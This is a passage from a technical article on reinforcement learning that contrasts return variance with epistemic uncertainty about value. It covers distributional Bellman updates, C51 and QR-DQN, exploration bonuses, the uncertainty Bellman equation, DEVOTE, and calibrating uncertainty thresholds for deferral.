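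The *D* means that the two sides have the same distribution. To use the equation, an algorithm starts with a guess at the return distribution in every state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the distribution of *r* + γ*G*(*s′*), using the current guess for the next state.

Bellemare and colleagues call the result a "value distribution", although it is a distribution of returns in one environment. They stress that it describes randomness in the agent's interaction with the environment, not uncertainty about the environment.

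For a fixed policy, the updates converge to the true return distribution. Bellemare and colleagues prove this with the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If we apply one update to two sets of guesses, with the same reward and next state for both, the reward cancels and the discount multiplies the gap by γ. Averaging over next states can't make the gap larger than the largest gap in any state, so each update shrinks the maximum distance to at most γ times its previous value.

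Whether an update brings two return distributions closer together depends on how distance is measured. Total variation distance measures how much probability the distributions place differently, regardless of how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose one return is always 0 and the other is always 1. An update with no reward leaves the first at 0 and changes the second to γ. Their Wasserstein distance falls from 1 to γ, but their total variation distance stays at its maximum. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the updates also converge in Cramér distance, which compares cumulative probabilities. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) restates the Wasserstein result with costs in place of rewards, for agents that have to limit harm.

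If we take the variance of both sides of the distributional Bellman equation and apply the law of total variance, conditioning on the reward and the next state, we get Sobel's recursion. The variance of a perfectly learned return distribution is therefore the return variance, and it does not include the agent's epistemic uncertainty about value.

Bellemare and colleagues also state that each update shrinks the difference between the variances under two guesses about the returns by a factor of γ². This is true if the guesses have the same means, but their proof leaves out the variance between next-state means. Suppose a state leads to A or B with equal chance and no reward. Under the first guess, the return is certain to be 0 from both A and B. Under the second, it is certain to be 0 from A and 100 from B. Every variance starts at 0 under both guesses. After one update at γ = 0.9, the first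 state's variance is 0 under the first guess and 0.81 × 2,500 = 2,025 under the second. The variances still converge, but only as the means converge.

Convergence also becomes less reliable if the agent keeps switching to the action with the highest estimated mean return. In an example by Bellemare and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives ε + 1 or ε − 1 with equal probability, where ε is small and positive. If the agent underestimates the risky action's mean by 2ε, it switches to the safe action. With ε = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the mean changes the predicted standard deviation from 1 to 0. This can happen because the return distribution depends on the policy, and two policies with nearly equal values can have very different spreads.

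### Two ways to store a distribution

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so the agent needs an approximation. The categorical method of Bellemare and colleagues fixes a list of possible returns and learns a probability for each. Their best-known agent, C51, uses 51 returns from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. The update moves each return *z* to *r* + γ*z*. This new value usually falls between two returns on the list, so the method splits its probability between them, with more going to the nearer one. For example, if the new value is 1.1, ¼ of its probability goes to 0.8 and ¾ to 1.2.

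The split preserves the mean but adds variance, here 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. It can add at most 0.2² = 0.04 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the total can reach 0.04 × 50.3 = 2.0. A C51 agent could therefore learn a standard deviation of up to 1.4 for a return that never varies. Bellemare and colleagues found wide, roughly bell-shaped distributions in Atari games, which are deterministic, and suspected an effect of this kind.

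In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) fix the probabilities and learn the returns. Their agent, QR-DQN, stores *N* returns with probability 1/*N* each and trains them to match evenly spaced quantiles of the return distribution. For the 90% quantile, the training penalty for an estimate that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The average penalty is smallest when 90% of returns fall below the estimate. Dabney and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, repeated Bellman updates still converge when each is followed by this quantile approximation.

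Quantiles don't need a preset range, but they can miss rare disasters. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.25% point. If a run from some state loses 10,000 with probability 0.1% and otherwise earns 0, all 200 quantiles are 0, so the stored distribution has variance 0 even though the return variance is about 99,900. A risk-averse agent using these quantiles would treat the state as riskless, however much data it had.

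Across 57 Atari games, C51's median score was 178% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN, a similar agent that learns only means. QR-DQN's median was 33 percentage points higher than C51's. Except when exploring at random, C51 and QR-DQN chose the action with the highest mean return under the learned distributions. Their scores therefore show that learning a distribution helps train the network, but not that the distribution's spread is useful for choosing actions.

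### Caution based on a low quantile

Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, tested using the spread of returns to make an agent more cautious. They trained a quantile agent in CARLA, a driving simulator, and then let it choose actions by either the mean or the 10% quantile of the return. Each version drove 1,000 episodes, about 100 km in total.

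The cautious version averaged 4.55 km per opposite-lane incident, against 1.35 km for the other version, and 52.33 km per pedestrian collision, against 16.41 km. The distances imply only 2 pedestrian collisions against 6, which is too few to conclude much. But the cautious version hit other cars more often, about 150 times against 64, although the average impact was less than half as strong. Across all collision types, the cautious version had about 152 collisions and the other had about 98.

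The learned distribution also described returns under the policy used in training, but the car followed a different, more cautious one. Because the car reapplied its criterion in every state, its choices could be inconsistent in the same way as in the coin example.

### What the learned spread means

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues point out that, with plenty of data and apart from approximation errors, the variance of the learned distribution converges to the return variance. Some of the apparent randomness can come from the agent itself. Bellemare and colleagues list three sources of it in deterministic Atari games: different situations that look the same to the agent, a changing policy, and approximation errors. In Pong, for example, the exact timing of a reward depends on memory that the agent can't see, so the learned distribution has two peaks.

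With little data, the spread also depends on the network's initialization. Mavrin and colleagues illustrate this by training quantiles that initially cover a wide range. If the data never vary, the quantiles slowly converge to the one true outcome, and any remaining spread comes only from incomplete training. When the data do vary, the spread also includes chance, which is hard to separate from the effect of incomplete training.

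The network has not been trained to give the correct spread on an unfamiliar input. Before training, a categorical network that assigns equal probabilities to C51's 51 returns has a variance of 34.7 everywhere, while a quantile network with every quantile set to 0 has a variance of 0. This difference comes entirely from the initial settings. Training on other states then changes both variances, because the network shares its parameters across states. An unfamiliar state that resembles a familiar, predictable one can therefore end up with a narrow distribution even if it is dangerous. Dabney and colleagues state that the distribution is not designed to capture uncertainty in the value estimate. Estimating that uncertainty requires an addition such as an ensemble of return distributions.

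### Return spread as an exploration bonus

To learn, an agent has to try actions that don't currently look best. A common approach adds a bonus for uncertainty, so the agent picks the action with the highest mean plus *c* times a standard deviation. The bonus should shrink as the agent learns about an action, but the spread of the action's returns doesn't shrink with learning. Suppose *c* = 1 and the agent can flip the fair coin, with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, or take a sure 90. The coin scores 100 and the sure payment scores 90, however often the agent has flipped the coin. Schmitt and colleagues argue more generally that an agent with a bonus based on return spread would keep choosing the noisiest action.

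Mavrin and colleagues demonstrated the failure with ten slot-machine arms. They drew the ten mean payouts from a standard normal distribution, and gave the best arm a standard deviation of 1 and the others 5. On average, the best of the ten means is about 1.5 and the second best about 1.0. With *c* = 1, each of the nine noisy arms gets a bonus 4 higher than the best arm's, which far outweighs the 0.5 difference in means. In their experiment, the agent learned the payouts and still avoided the best arm.

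The same problem occurs in replay, where an agent stores past steps and trains on them again. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues note that a standard method favours steps with large TD errors. This makes the agent keep replaying noisy steps even when its value estimates are already close to the true values.

Mavrin and colleagues' remedy is to let the bonus decay. They multiply the standard deviation by

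$$c_t = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{t}}$$

where *t* is the number of steps so far. They chose this rate because the error in estimated quantiles shrinks at about that speed. With *c* = 1, the multiplier is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.03 after 10,000. The noisy arms' advantage falls from 0.86 to 0.12, so the best arm can win, and in the experiment the decaying bonus did much better.

This keeps noisy returns from attracting the agent forever, but the scaled spread still doesn't measure uncertainty about value. For a single arm, the variance of the estimated mean is roughly the return variance divided by the number of pulls. The schedule divides by the total number of steps instead. If the agent has pulled an arm only twice in 10,000 steps, a bonus based on pulls would multiply the arm's standard deviation by √(9.21 / 2) = 2.1, about 70 times the schedule's multiplier. An agent that first reaches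 a new region late in training therefore gets almost no bonus for exploring it.

They also replaced the full variance with one computed from only the upper half of the quantiles, on the grounds that an optimistic agent should care about unusually good returns. This version did much better than the ordinary variance in a test with skewed payouts. The reason is unclear, because the best arm had a short upper tail and the others had long ones, so the new bonus should have favored the others.

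On 49 Atari games, the full method collected on average 483% more reward over training than QR-DQN, with especially large gains in a few hard games such as Venture. When Mavrin and colleagues kept the multiplier constant in Venture, performance fell sharply. *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the decaying bonus and reports better exploration with more accurate variance estimates. But Atari games have little true randomness, so they don't test how well a bonus works under noise.

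### When the spread comes from the agent's own policy

Optimism about spread can make sense in a deterministic environment. Suppose a door leads to a room with two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 0 and one that always gives 100, and the agent presses one at random. The mean return and the standard deviation are both 50, as for the fair coin, but the agent can learn to press the better button and always get 100. If another door gives a certain 60, an agent that compares means takes the 60, while an optimistic one finds the 100. If the first door led to the coin instead, the optimistic agent would get 10 less per visit on average than if it took the 60.

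*The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2018) makes this argument for deterministic tasks. In these tasks, all return variance comes from the agent's random choices, so a wide distribution suggests that the agent could do better by changing its policy. As the policy settles, the returns stop varying and the bonus disappears without needing a decay schedule.

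Moerland and colleagues tested the idea on chains of up to 100 states, with two actions in each state. Only one sequence of actions leads to a reward, and the correct action varies randomly between states. On the longest chain, an agent acting at random would find the reward about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. An agent that usually took the best-looking action and occasionally a random one learned nothing on the longer chains. Agents that used the spread of a learned return distribution solved even the 100-state chain. They also learned better than the comparison agent on a version of FrozenLake, a grid task, with the random slipping removed.

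Return variance probably does not explain the result on the chain. For a random policy and a reward of 1, the return variance at the start is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The networks started with wide distributions, and Moerland and colleagues observed that these narrowed quickly for actions that ended the episode, while the path along the chain stayed wider. The remaining width therefore showed where the agent had not yet learned what would happen. The spread worked as a rough substitute for value uncertainty in this task because the initial distributions were wide and the environment added no noise of its own.

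Moerland and colleagues leave open how the return distribution relates to epistemic uncertainty. They note that in a random environment, the agent should be optimistic only about the spread in returns caused by its own policy, and should average over the spread caused by the environment. A single learned return distribution doesn't separate these two sources of spread.

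## The Bellman equation for uncertainty about expected value

With unlimited computing power, an agent could measure value uncertainty by drawing many environments from its posterior, solving the Bellman equation in each to find every state's value, and taking the variance of each state's values across the draws. For the bent coin with no flips seen, this gives 833. The agent has to use the value in each drawn environment rather than a sampled return, because flipping the coin once in each environment and taking the variance of the payouts would give 2,500, the total predictive variance.

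Solving so many environments is too slow for large tasks. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) derives a recursion that needs only the posterior-mean model. The solution of this uncertainty Bellman equation (UBE) is an upper bound on value uncertainty.

### Local uncertainty

The equation uses action values. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π. In an environment drawn from the posterior, with mean rewards μ and transition probabilities *P*, action values satisfy

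$$Q(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

O'Donoghue and colleagues use no discount because their episodes have a fixed number of steps. To bound the variance of *Q*(*s*, *a*), they add the variance of the unknown reward at this step, which is independent of the rest, to a bound on the variance of the remaining sum. That sum is an average over next states and actions, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so they can bound each next state's contribution separately. Each contribution contains a product of two unknowns, the chance of reaching the state and the value there. They split the error in this product into one part for each unknown, and in the part for the chance, they replace the value by *Q*<sub>max</sub>, the largest size any value can have.

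This gives the UBE, in which *u* is the bound and *P̄* is the posterior average of *P*:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,u(s',a')$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mu(s,a)\big) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(s' \mid s,a)\big)}{\bar P(s' \mid s,a)}$$

The source term ν is the local uncertainty, which covers ignorance about the reward and the next state for one state and action. At the end of the episode, *u* and the true variance are both zero. The recursion works backward from there and never multiplies later uncertainty by a negative weight, so *u* can't fall below the true variance at any step.

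The proof assumes that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode and that mean rewards lie in a known range. It also assumes that the agent's uncertainty about one state and action is independent of its uncertainty about later ones.

Local uncertainty shrinks as the agent gathers data. If the rewards and the prior on their mean are Gaussian, the variance of the mean reward is at most σ<sub>r</sub>² / *n* after *n* visits, where σ<sub>r</sub>² is the variance of the reward noise. With a Dirichlet prior on the transitions, the sum in the second term is at most the number of possible next states, *K*, divided by *n*. Together these give

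$$\nu(s,a) \le \frac{\sigma_r^2 + Q_{\max}^2 K}{n}$$

A hundred times more visits therefore reduce this limit to a hundredth of its size.

Propagation matters when a familiar state leads to an unfamiliar one. Suppose a corridor of ten states leads to a room, the agent knows all the transitions, and every reward has noise of variance 1. The agent has collected each corridor reward 1,000 times and the room's reward once. The local uncertainty is about 0.001 in each corridor state and 1 in the room, so the UBE gives 10 × 0.001 + 1 = 1.01 at the corridor's entrance. An agent that used only the local uncertainty at the entrance, 0.001, would have almost no reason to explore the corridor.

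### How loose the bound is

The bent coin shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose heads leads to a state worth 100, tails leads to a state worth 0, and half of *n* flips were heads. The sum in the local uncertainty is 1 / (*n* + 3), so with *Q*<sub>max</sub> = 100 the UBE gives 10,000 / (*n* + 3). The actual value uncertainty is a quarter of that, 2,500 / (*n* + 3). The UBE figure would be exact if the tails state were worth −100, because *Q*<sub>max</sub> limits the size of a value but not its sign. If both states were worth 100, the value would be certain, but the UBE would still give 10,000 / (*n* + 3).

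Averaging over next states loosens the UBE's upper bound further. Suppose an action leads to A or B, each with a known probability of ½, and the values of A and B are unknown and independent, each with variance 100. The action's value is the average of the two, so its variance is 50, but the UBE gives ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100. Luis and colleagues later derived a recursion that is exact under similar assumptions.

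### Why variances add and standard deviations don't

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare the UBE with a common exploration bonus, which the agent adds to each reward in proportion to the standard deviation of the reward's estimate. In their example, the agent chooses between two actions. The first gives one reward with noise variance σ² and ends the episode. The second leads through a chain of *H* states, each with an independent reward of noise variance σ² / *H*. The agent knows the transitions and has tried each action *n* times.

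For the first action, the variance of the estimated value is σ² / *n*. For the second, each estimated reward has variance σ² / (*Hn*), and the *H* variances add up to σ² / *n*. The agent is equally uncertain about both actions, and the UBE gives this answer. Adding standard deviations along the chain gives a different result:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

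This is √*H* times the true standard deviation, or about 3.2 times for *H* = 10. The sum is too large because independent errors partly cancel, while adding standard deviations amounts to assuming that they all have the same sign. The agent would have to take the second action *H* times as often to bring its bonus down to the first action's.

They simulated this with *H* = 10, σ = 1, and mean returns of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. Suppose the agent has tried each action four times, its estimates are exactly right, and the bonus has weight 1. The first action scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the second scores 0 + 1.58 = 1.58, so the agent picks the worse one. With the correct standard deviations, the scores are 1.5 and 0.5.

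Averaged over 500 runs, the agent that summed standard deviations took much longer to settle on the better action than the agent that used the UBE. But the agents also chose actions differently. The UBE agent used Thompson sampling, drawing a value for each action from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and variance and taking the action with the highest draw. The other agent always took the action with the highest score, and the multiplier on its bonus grew with time. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence than the algebra, which holds as long as the errors are independent. If one unknown quantity shifted all ten rewards together, the errors wouldn't cancel and adding standard deviations would be correct.

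### Learning the uncertainty with a network

In a large task the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't use visit counts directly. O'Donoghue and colleagues replace 1/*n* with a quantity from linear regression. They treat the output of the network's last hidden layer as a vector of features φ(*s*), and the action values as weighted sums of these features. If the rows of Φ<sub>a</sub> are the features of every state where the agent has taken action *a*, the estimated inverse count is

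$$\hat n^{-1}(s,a) = \phi(s)^\top (\Phi_a^\top \Phi_a)^{-1} \phi(s)$$

With one feature per state, this is exactly 1/*n*. In general, it is small for a state whose features resemble those of many past states and large for a state whose features point in directions the data hasn't covered. The agent can update the inverse matrix after each step without recomputing it from scratch.

O'Donoghue and colleagues see an advantage in learned features, since the network can ignore a change in a game's background and focus on the ball. But the estimate also leaves out the agent's uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network hasn't learned that some detail matters, it can give a dangerous new state the same features as a state the agent has seen 100 times. The new state then gets an inverse count of about 0.01 even though the agent has never been there.

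A second output head, which is an extra branch of the network, learns *u*. It trains like a value function, with the inverse count in place of the reward and the discount squared:

$$\text{target for } u(s,a) = \hat n^{-1}(s,a) + \gamma^2\,u(s',a')$$

Training this head doesn't change the shared layers, so it can't disturb the value estimates. For each action, the agent draws ζ from a standard normal distribution. It then takes the action with the highest *Q* + βζ√*u*, where β scales the uncertainty.

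The 2018 experiments covered 57 Atari games and changed only how DQN explores. One version of the agent updated *u* from one step at a time, and the other added up inverse counts over 150 steps before each update. A comparison agent added the square root of the same inverse count to its reward. Each agent trained on 200 million frames per game, with three runs, and scores are percentages of human performance:

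| Agent | Median | Mean | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 689% | 21 |
| DQN with a bonus in the reward | 77% | 473% | 24 |
| DQN with UBE, one step | 95% | 776% | 26 |
| DQN with UBE, 150 steps | 126% | 440% | 35 |

One game, Atlantis, dominates the means, so the medians are more informative. By the median, the bonus agent did no better than plain DQN, although it used the same local signal as the UBE agents. That suggests the UBE agents' gain came more from how they propagated and used uncertainty than from the inverse counts themselves. But the bonus agent acted at random some of the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate propagation.

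O'Donoghue and colleagues describe the deep version as "firmly in the territory of heuristic". The upper bound no longer holds because Atari agents revisit states, the policy keeps changing, the local uncertainty is approximate, and the network doesn't solve the UBE exactly. The scale of *u* is also tuned. In theory it depends on the reward noise and the largest possible value, but O'Donoghue and colleagues set β to 0.01 because it performed well in a search. For longer runs on Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are hard to find, they used 0.016. This change multiplies every implied variance by 2.56, even if the agent has observed exactly the same data.

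### A posterior over all the weights

Epistemic value estimation, Schmitt and colleagues' method, includes uncertainty about every weight in the network, not only those in the last layer. It uses a model of the return distribution, which gives the probability of the data under any set of weights. With enough data and under standard statistical conditions, the posterior over the weights is approximately a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance equal to the inverse Fisher information divided by the number of observations. The Fisher information measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. The agent approximates it with a running average of squared gradients, draws a set of weights from the posterior, and acts on the values those weights give. The uncertainty about a state's value is the variance of that value across many draws.

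The example agent models the return as Gaussian with the same variance in every state. This is a crude description of return variance, but the method uses it only to compute the posterior over the mean.

The agent was tested on Deep Sea, a grid where a diver sinks one row per step and moves left or right. The diver reaches the treasure only by moving right every time. On a 30 × 30 grid, that is one sequence in 2²⁹, or about 540 million. The agent found the treasure in more than 70% of 10,000 episodes, while DQN failed. On a wider set of benchmarks, it matched an ensemble of 20 networks while using a twentieth of the parameters. Its uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the action values after 100 random episodes of Deep Sea, fell roughly in line with the number of visits and was far higher for actions the agent had never tried.

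The agent uses randomly drawn weights to compute the next state's value in its training target, so that uncertainty from later states carries back to earlier ones. When Schmitt and colleagues used the best-fitting weights instead, the exploration score dropped sharply.

It isn't obvious that this procedure settles down, because each new posterior depends on targets drawn from the previous one. A proof comes from van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith, in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*. They treat each update as a draw from the current distribution of values, followed by an ordinary Bellman update and some independent noise. For fixed data, each update multiplies the Wasserstein distance between any two starting distributions by at most γ, so every start leads to the same limit. When the agent is evaluating a fixed policy, the mean of the limit is the ordinary value. The covariance matrix Σ of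 the action values satisfies

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_\varepsilon + \gamma^2\,T\,\Sigma\,T^\top$$

where *T* contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs and Σ<sub>ε</sub> is the covariance of the noise. This recursion keeps track of how errors in different states relate to each other, so it gives the correct 50 in the example with A and B. But a procedure can converge to the wrong variance. The noise is new at every update, which can make the limit too narrow if the agent revisits states.

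### Measuring uncertainty by copying a random function

Two newer methods train a network to reproduce a random function and treat the network's remaining error as uncertainty, rather than estimating counts or a posterior over weights.

Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, start with a fixed, randomly initialized network *g* and treat its output as a value function. They work out the reward that would make this true:

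$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a')$$

A second network *u* then learns values from this artificial reward by TD learning. It recovers *g* if the data cover everything the policy will do, but training does not constrain *u* to match *g* beyond the point where the policy would leave the data. The squared difference (*u* − *g*)² is the uncertainty estimate.

They illustrate this with a chain where the data contain only action *a*, but the policy takes action *b* in the third state. Suppose *u* differs from *g* by 2 for that untried action, and γ is 0.7. The learning rule discounts the error as it passes it back, so the error is 1.4 in the second state and 0.98 in the first. The squared errors are 4, 1.96 and 0.96. They shrink by a factor of γ² with each step back, as in the UBE, but the method needs no separate estimate of local uncertainty.

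Zanger and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance across an ensemble of independently trained value networks. In an experiment, they trained agents on a fixed record of behaviour in a grid world where the task is to open a door of a given colour. The policy that produced the record was expert but systematically failed in some cases, such as doors on the north wall. At the start of each episode, the agent rejected a fixed number of tasks, then had to attempt one of the rest. On the largest grids, rejecting tasks at random gave an average return of 3.39. Ensembles of 3 and 35 networks gave 4.64 and 6.53, and the new method gave 6.72 with a single model. The 90% confidence intervals for the new method and the 35-network ensemble overlap.

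This is close to deferral, but it tests only whether the agent can rank tasks. The agent would reject the same doors if every uncertainty were ten times larger. It never had to decide that all the tasks were safe or that none were.

The method also measures a narrower kind of uncertainty than the UBE. Suppose an agent with a table flips the bent coin once. The artificial reward has no noise, so *u* can match *g* exactly after that flip. The method's uncertainty estimate is then 0, while the actual value uncertainty is 556. In a table, the method detects whether the data cover a state and action, but it misses the uncertainty that comes from seeing only a few noisy outcomes.

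Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, use a similar idea in their algorithm DEVOTE. They argue that when one network has to both learn the reward and cancel a random function, the random function acts as noise in the TD target. DEVOTE therefore uses separate networks. One learns ordinary values. A second, the corrector, learns to cancel a fixed random function at every state and action in the data, leaving a remainder that is near zero in familiar places and larger elsewhere. A third learns the discounted sum of the remainders that the agent will meet later. DEVOTE does this for eight random functions at once.

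If the remainders keep their signs, the spread of their sums across the random functions estimates the uncertainty about value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that propagating absolute values instead improved exploration in a spiral maze and in a simulated running task. But sums of absolute values no longer measure the standard deviation of the value. Suppose the remainders at ten successive states are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without discounting, their signed sum has standard deviation √10 = 3.2, while their absolute values add up to 8.0 on average. O'Donoghue and colleagues warned about the same kind of inflation.

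The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the chain example, the agent had to find the better of two actions, so exaggerated uncertainty about the longer one led to wasted exploration. Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured how many different states the agent reached without any reward. A long unfamiliar stretch is more useful for that purpose than a short one, and using absolute values prevents novelty in one state from cancelling novelty in another.

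Averaged over five runs, DEVOTE reached more states than any of the four comparison methods in the maze and the running task, and matched the best of them on a 50 × 50 Deep Sea. It also had the highest returns in two simulated robot tasks where the agent had to look beyond an easy source of reward. The evidence that DEVOTE explores well is good, but the paper offers no theoretical guarantee that DEVOTE's uncertainty is calibrated.

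### From exploration to a threshold

An estimate of value uncertainty is calibrated if its size matches the errors in the agent's value predictions. An agent that asks for help whenever its estimated standard deviation exceeds 10 needs a calibrated estimate, because the threshold is in units of reward. An agent that uses the estimate to explore mostly needs it to be higher in less familiar places and to fall as the agent learns. If the scale is wrong, someone can tune a multiplier until the agent explores well.

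Good exploration is therefore weak evidence of calibration. In epistemic value estimation, one setting divides the variance of the sampled weights, and any value from 1 to 100 balanced exploration and performance well, even though the standard deviation of the weights changes by a factor of 10 across that range. *EUBRL* replaces the reward with a mixture of expected reward and local uncertainty, giving more weight to the uncertainty where the agent knows less, and doesn't estimate the variance of the value. The local uncertainty shrinks like 1/√*n* and has a free scaling factor. For a broad class of priors, the loss from exploring still grows at close to the lowest rate any algorithm can achieve over a long run.

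Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured two aspects of calibration on eight standard regression datasets, withholding a range of inputs from training. The first was how often an unfamiliar, badly predicted input got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The second was the correlation between predicted uncertainty and the size of the error.

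| Method | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random functions from ordinary networks | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| DEVOTE's random functions, set to vary rapidly | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The method that best detected unfamiliar inputs was, by a small margin, the worst at predicting the size of the error. The errors were measured against a network trained on all the data rather than the true function, so the correlations are approximate. Even so, a correlation of 0.18 is far too weak to justify setting a threshold on expected error.

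DEVOTE also uses periodic resets, which help exploration but would interfere with a threshold. Every 250,000 steps, it moves the weights of the network that propagates novelty halfway toward new random values so that the network can keep adapting. After a reset, the agent's uncertainty about a state could cross a threshold even though the agent had learned nothing new about it.

The original UBE is safer where its assumptions hold, because an upper bound leads the agent to ask for help too often rather than too rarely. Suppose the agent should ask for help with the bent coin until the standard deviation of its value estimate falls to 10 (a variance of 100). The actual value uncertainty reaches 100 after 22 flips, but the UBE bound takes about 97, so the agent asks about 75 more times than it needs to. This protection disappears when a neural network approximates the bound, because the network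 can underestimate it. Zanger and colleagues list this underestimation as an open problem.

Using any of these learned signals as a threshold would require setting its scale by comparing it with actual value errors, which is possible in a simulator. Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a policy for balancing a pole on a cart, started it from chosen states, and averaged 16 runs from each to get reference values. DEVOTE's training method tracked these values closely in states the policy often visited and gave higher uncertainty elsewhere. Its value predictions were still poor in parts of the rarely visited regions, and the researchers caution that its predicted standard deviations aren't calibrated confidence intervals. A scale fitted to familiar states could therefore be wrong in unfamiliar ones, where the agent most needs to know when to ask.

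## How the two recursions are related and where they part

Return variance and value uncertainty both build up along the agent's future path, and their recursions have the same form. Write σ² for return variance, *U* for value uncertainty, *P* for the actual transition probabilities under the policy and *P̄* for their posterior averages. Then

$$\sigma^2(s) = \mathbb{E}[\delta^2 \mid s] + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,\sigma^2(s')$$

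$$U(s) = \ell(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\,U(s')$$

where δ is the TD error and ℓ is the local uncertainty, the agent's ignorance about the reward and the next state at *s*. Both recursions discount by γ², but they differ in the source term.

### One update rule, two inputs

An agent can learn either quantity with Sherstan and colleagues' direct method, whose update rule treats the source term as a reward. If the source is the squared TD error, the estimate approaches the return variance once the values are accurate. If the source is local uncertainty, the estimate approaches the value uncertainty or a bound on it. The network, discount and training loss can be the same in both cases, so a programmer has to check the source term to know which quantity the agent is estimating.

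Suppose an agent walks down a long corridor and never returns to a state. It knows the transitions, every reward has noise of variance 1, and γ is 0.9. After the agent has seen each reward 100 times, propagating squared TD errors gives an estimate of about 5.26, while propagating local uncertainty of 1/100 per state gives 0.0526. After 10,000 observations, the first estimate is still about 5.26 and the second is 0.000526. The standard deviations are then about 2.3, which is how far a single run's return typically is from the average, and 0.023, which is how far the agent's estimate of that average is likely to be off.

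### Deriving the exact recursion by subtraction

The recursion of O'Donoghue and colleagues gives an upper bound on value uncertainty. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) derives a source term that makes the recursion exact. Its proof expands the second moment of the value, but a shorter derivation applies Sobel's recursion twice and subtracts one result from the other. This derivation relies on the law of total variance, by which the value uncertainty is the total predictive variance minus the posterior average of the return variance. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) applies this law to the return from each state.

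The derivation needs three assumptions. The agent knows the rewards, which for simplicity depend only on the state. Its beliefs about the transitions from different states are independent of each other. The agent never visits the same state twice in a run.

The first step is to find the total predictive variance. The agent's predicted probability for a path is the posterior average of a product, with one transition probability for each step. No state repeats, so the factors are independent, and the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Each path therefore has the same probability in the agent's prediction as in the posterior-mean model. The return variance inside that model, *T*(*s*), is then the total predictive variance, and Sobel's recursion gives

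$$T(s) = \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\bar P}\big(\bar V(s')\big) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\,T(s')$$

Here *V̄* is the value in the posterior-mean model, which under these assumptions is also the posterior average of the value.

The second step applies Sobel's recursion inside each candidate environment *M* and averages over the posterior. The return variance at *s′* depends only on transitions from *s′* onward, so it is independent of the chance of moving from *s* to *s′*, and the average again splits into a product. Writing *A*(*s*) for the posterior average of the return variance,

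$$A(s) = \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}_{P_M}\big(V_M(s')\big)\big] + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\,A(s')$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the exact recursion, since *U* = *T* − *A*:

$$U(s) = \underbrace{\gamma^2\Big\{\mathrm{Var}_{\bar P}\big(\bar V(s')\big) - \mathbb{E}_M\big[\mathrm{Var}_{P_M}\big(V_M(s')\big)\big]\Big\}}_{\ell(s)} + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\,U(s')$$

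The first variance in the braces measures how much the next state's mean value varies in the averaged model, which mixes chance and ignorance. The second measures how much the next state's value varies by chance alone, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible. Luis and colleagues show that if the mean rewards are also unknown, and are independent of each other and of the transitions, the source term also includes the variance of the mean reward.

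A common way to estimate return variance is to fit a single transition model to the data and solve Sobel's equation for that model. If the model is the posterior mean, the equation for *T* implies that the result is the total predictive variance, which includes the agent's ignorance.

### A two-step example

An agent reaches a second state with unknown probability *p*, and from there it wins 100 with unknown probability *q*. Otherwise it gets nothing. There is no discounting (γ = 1). The agent's beliefs about *p* and *q* are independent, and each is a Beta(5,5) distribution, the posterior from a uniform prior after four successes and four failures. Each probability has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 / 11 = 0.0227, so the mean of its square is 0.2727.

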